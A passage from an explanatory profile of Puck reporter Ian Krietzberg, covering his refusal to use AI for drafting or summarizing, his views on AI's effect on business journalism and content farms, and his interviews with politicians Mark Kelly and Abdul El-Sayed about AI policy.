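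He is stricter about his own use of AI than many reporters. He does not use it to write drafts because he believes writers come to understand a topic by struggling through early drafts. He also does not let it summarize documents or filter his inbox. He told JSA+Partners that he has "paranoid trust issues" with any tool that takes him away from a primary source. The worry about summaries is practical, since a reporter who reads only a summary cannot know what it omits.

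Krietzberg does not expect everyone to follow his example. A few weeks later, his colleague Dylan Byers, who covers the media for Puck, interviewed him about AI's effect on business journalism, prompted by a run of disclosures about how Fortune and several technology reporters were using AI tools. Byers asked whether Nick Lichtenberg, whose use of AI was among the most extensive, was the future of the profession. Krietzberg answered that it depends on the business model, according to the extract in *How AI is impacting business journalism* (Roush, 2026).

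He said publishers that depend on clicks and page views will be strongly tempted to produce more stories at lower cost, and some may have to. He could imagine startups or weakened older brands returning to the "content-farm model", in which a site publishes large amounts of cheap material to attract traffic, even if readers trust it less. In April 2026, he thought AI was "nowhere near" producing better work than the best writers.

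Byers also asked whether the real story was individual journalists experimenting or institutions quietly redesigning their work to save money. Krietzberg said it was the institutions. He defended Alex Heath, a technology journalist who starts a story by dictating it to Anthropic's Claude, saying that Heath has a strong track record, made the choice himself and has an audience that does not seem to mind. He also hoped AI could cut small publications' administrative, legal and marketing costs, leaving them more money for reporting.

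His distinction between a writer's choice and an employer's is useful, but it may not last. If reporters who draft with AI prove faster, employers could come to expect that speed from everyone, and a refusal like Krietzberg's would be harder to sustain. He is relatively well protected at Puck, where subscribers pay for particular writers. That business model also gives him and Byers a stake in concluding that traffic-driven publishers have the most to fear.

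### Politics and the latest evidence of his post

He has continued to cover politicians' plans for AI. In September 2025 he interviewed Mark Kelly, the Arizona senator and former astronaut, who wanted AI companies to pay into a federal fund for infrastructure and worker retraining. Kelly argued that these companies were straining the country's infrastructure and threatening to replace its workers.

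In the summer of 2026 Krietzberg interviewed Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan endorsed by Bernie Sanders. El-Sayed had a more aggressive plan, proposing to break up large technology companies and draw up a list of "no-goes" for AI. In *Bernie's A.I. Warrior Has a No-Go List*, he presented AI as a question of affordability, criticized the Senate for its inaction, and dismissed what the article's introduction calls "the myth of Chinese domination", a reference to the fear of losing an AI race to China.

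That interview, from around early July 2026, is the latest evidence that Krietzberg was still writing for Puck. Whether he still held the post at the end of the year is unconfirmed.
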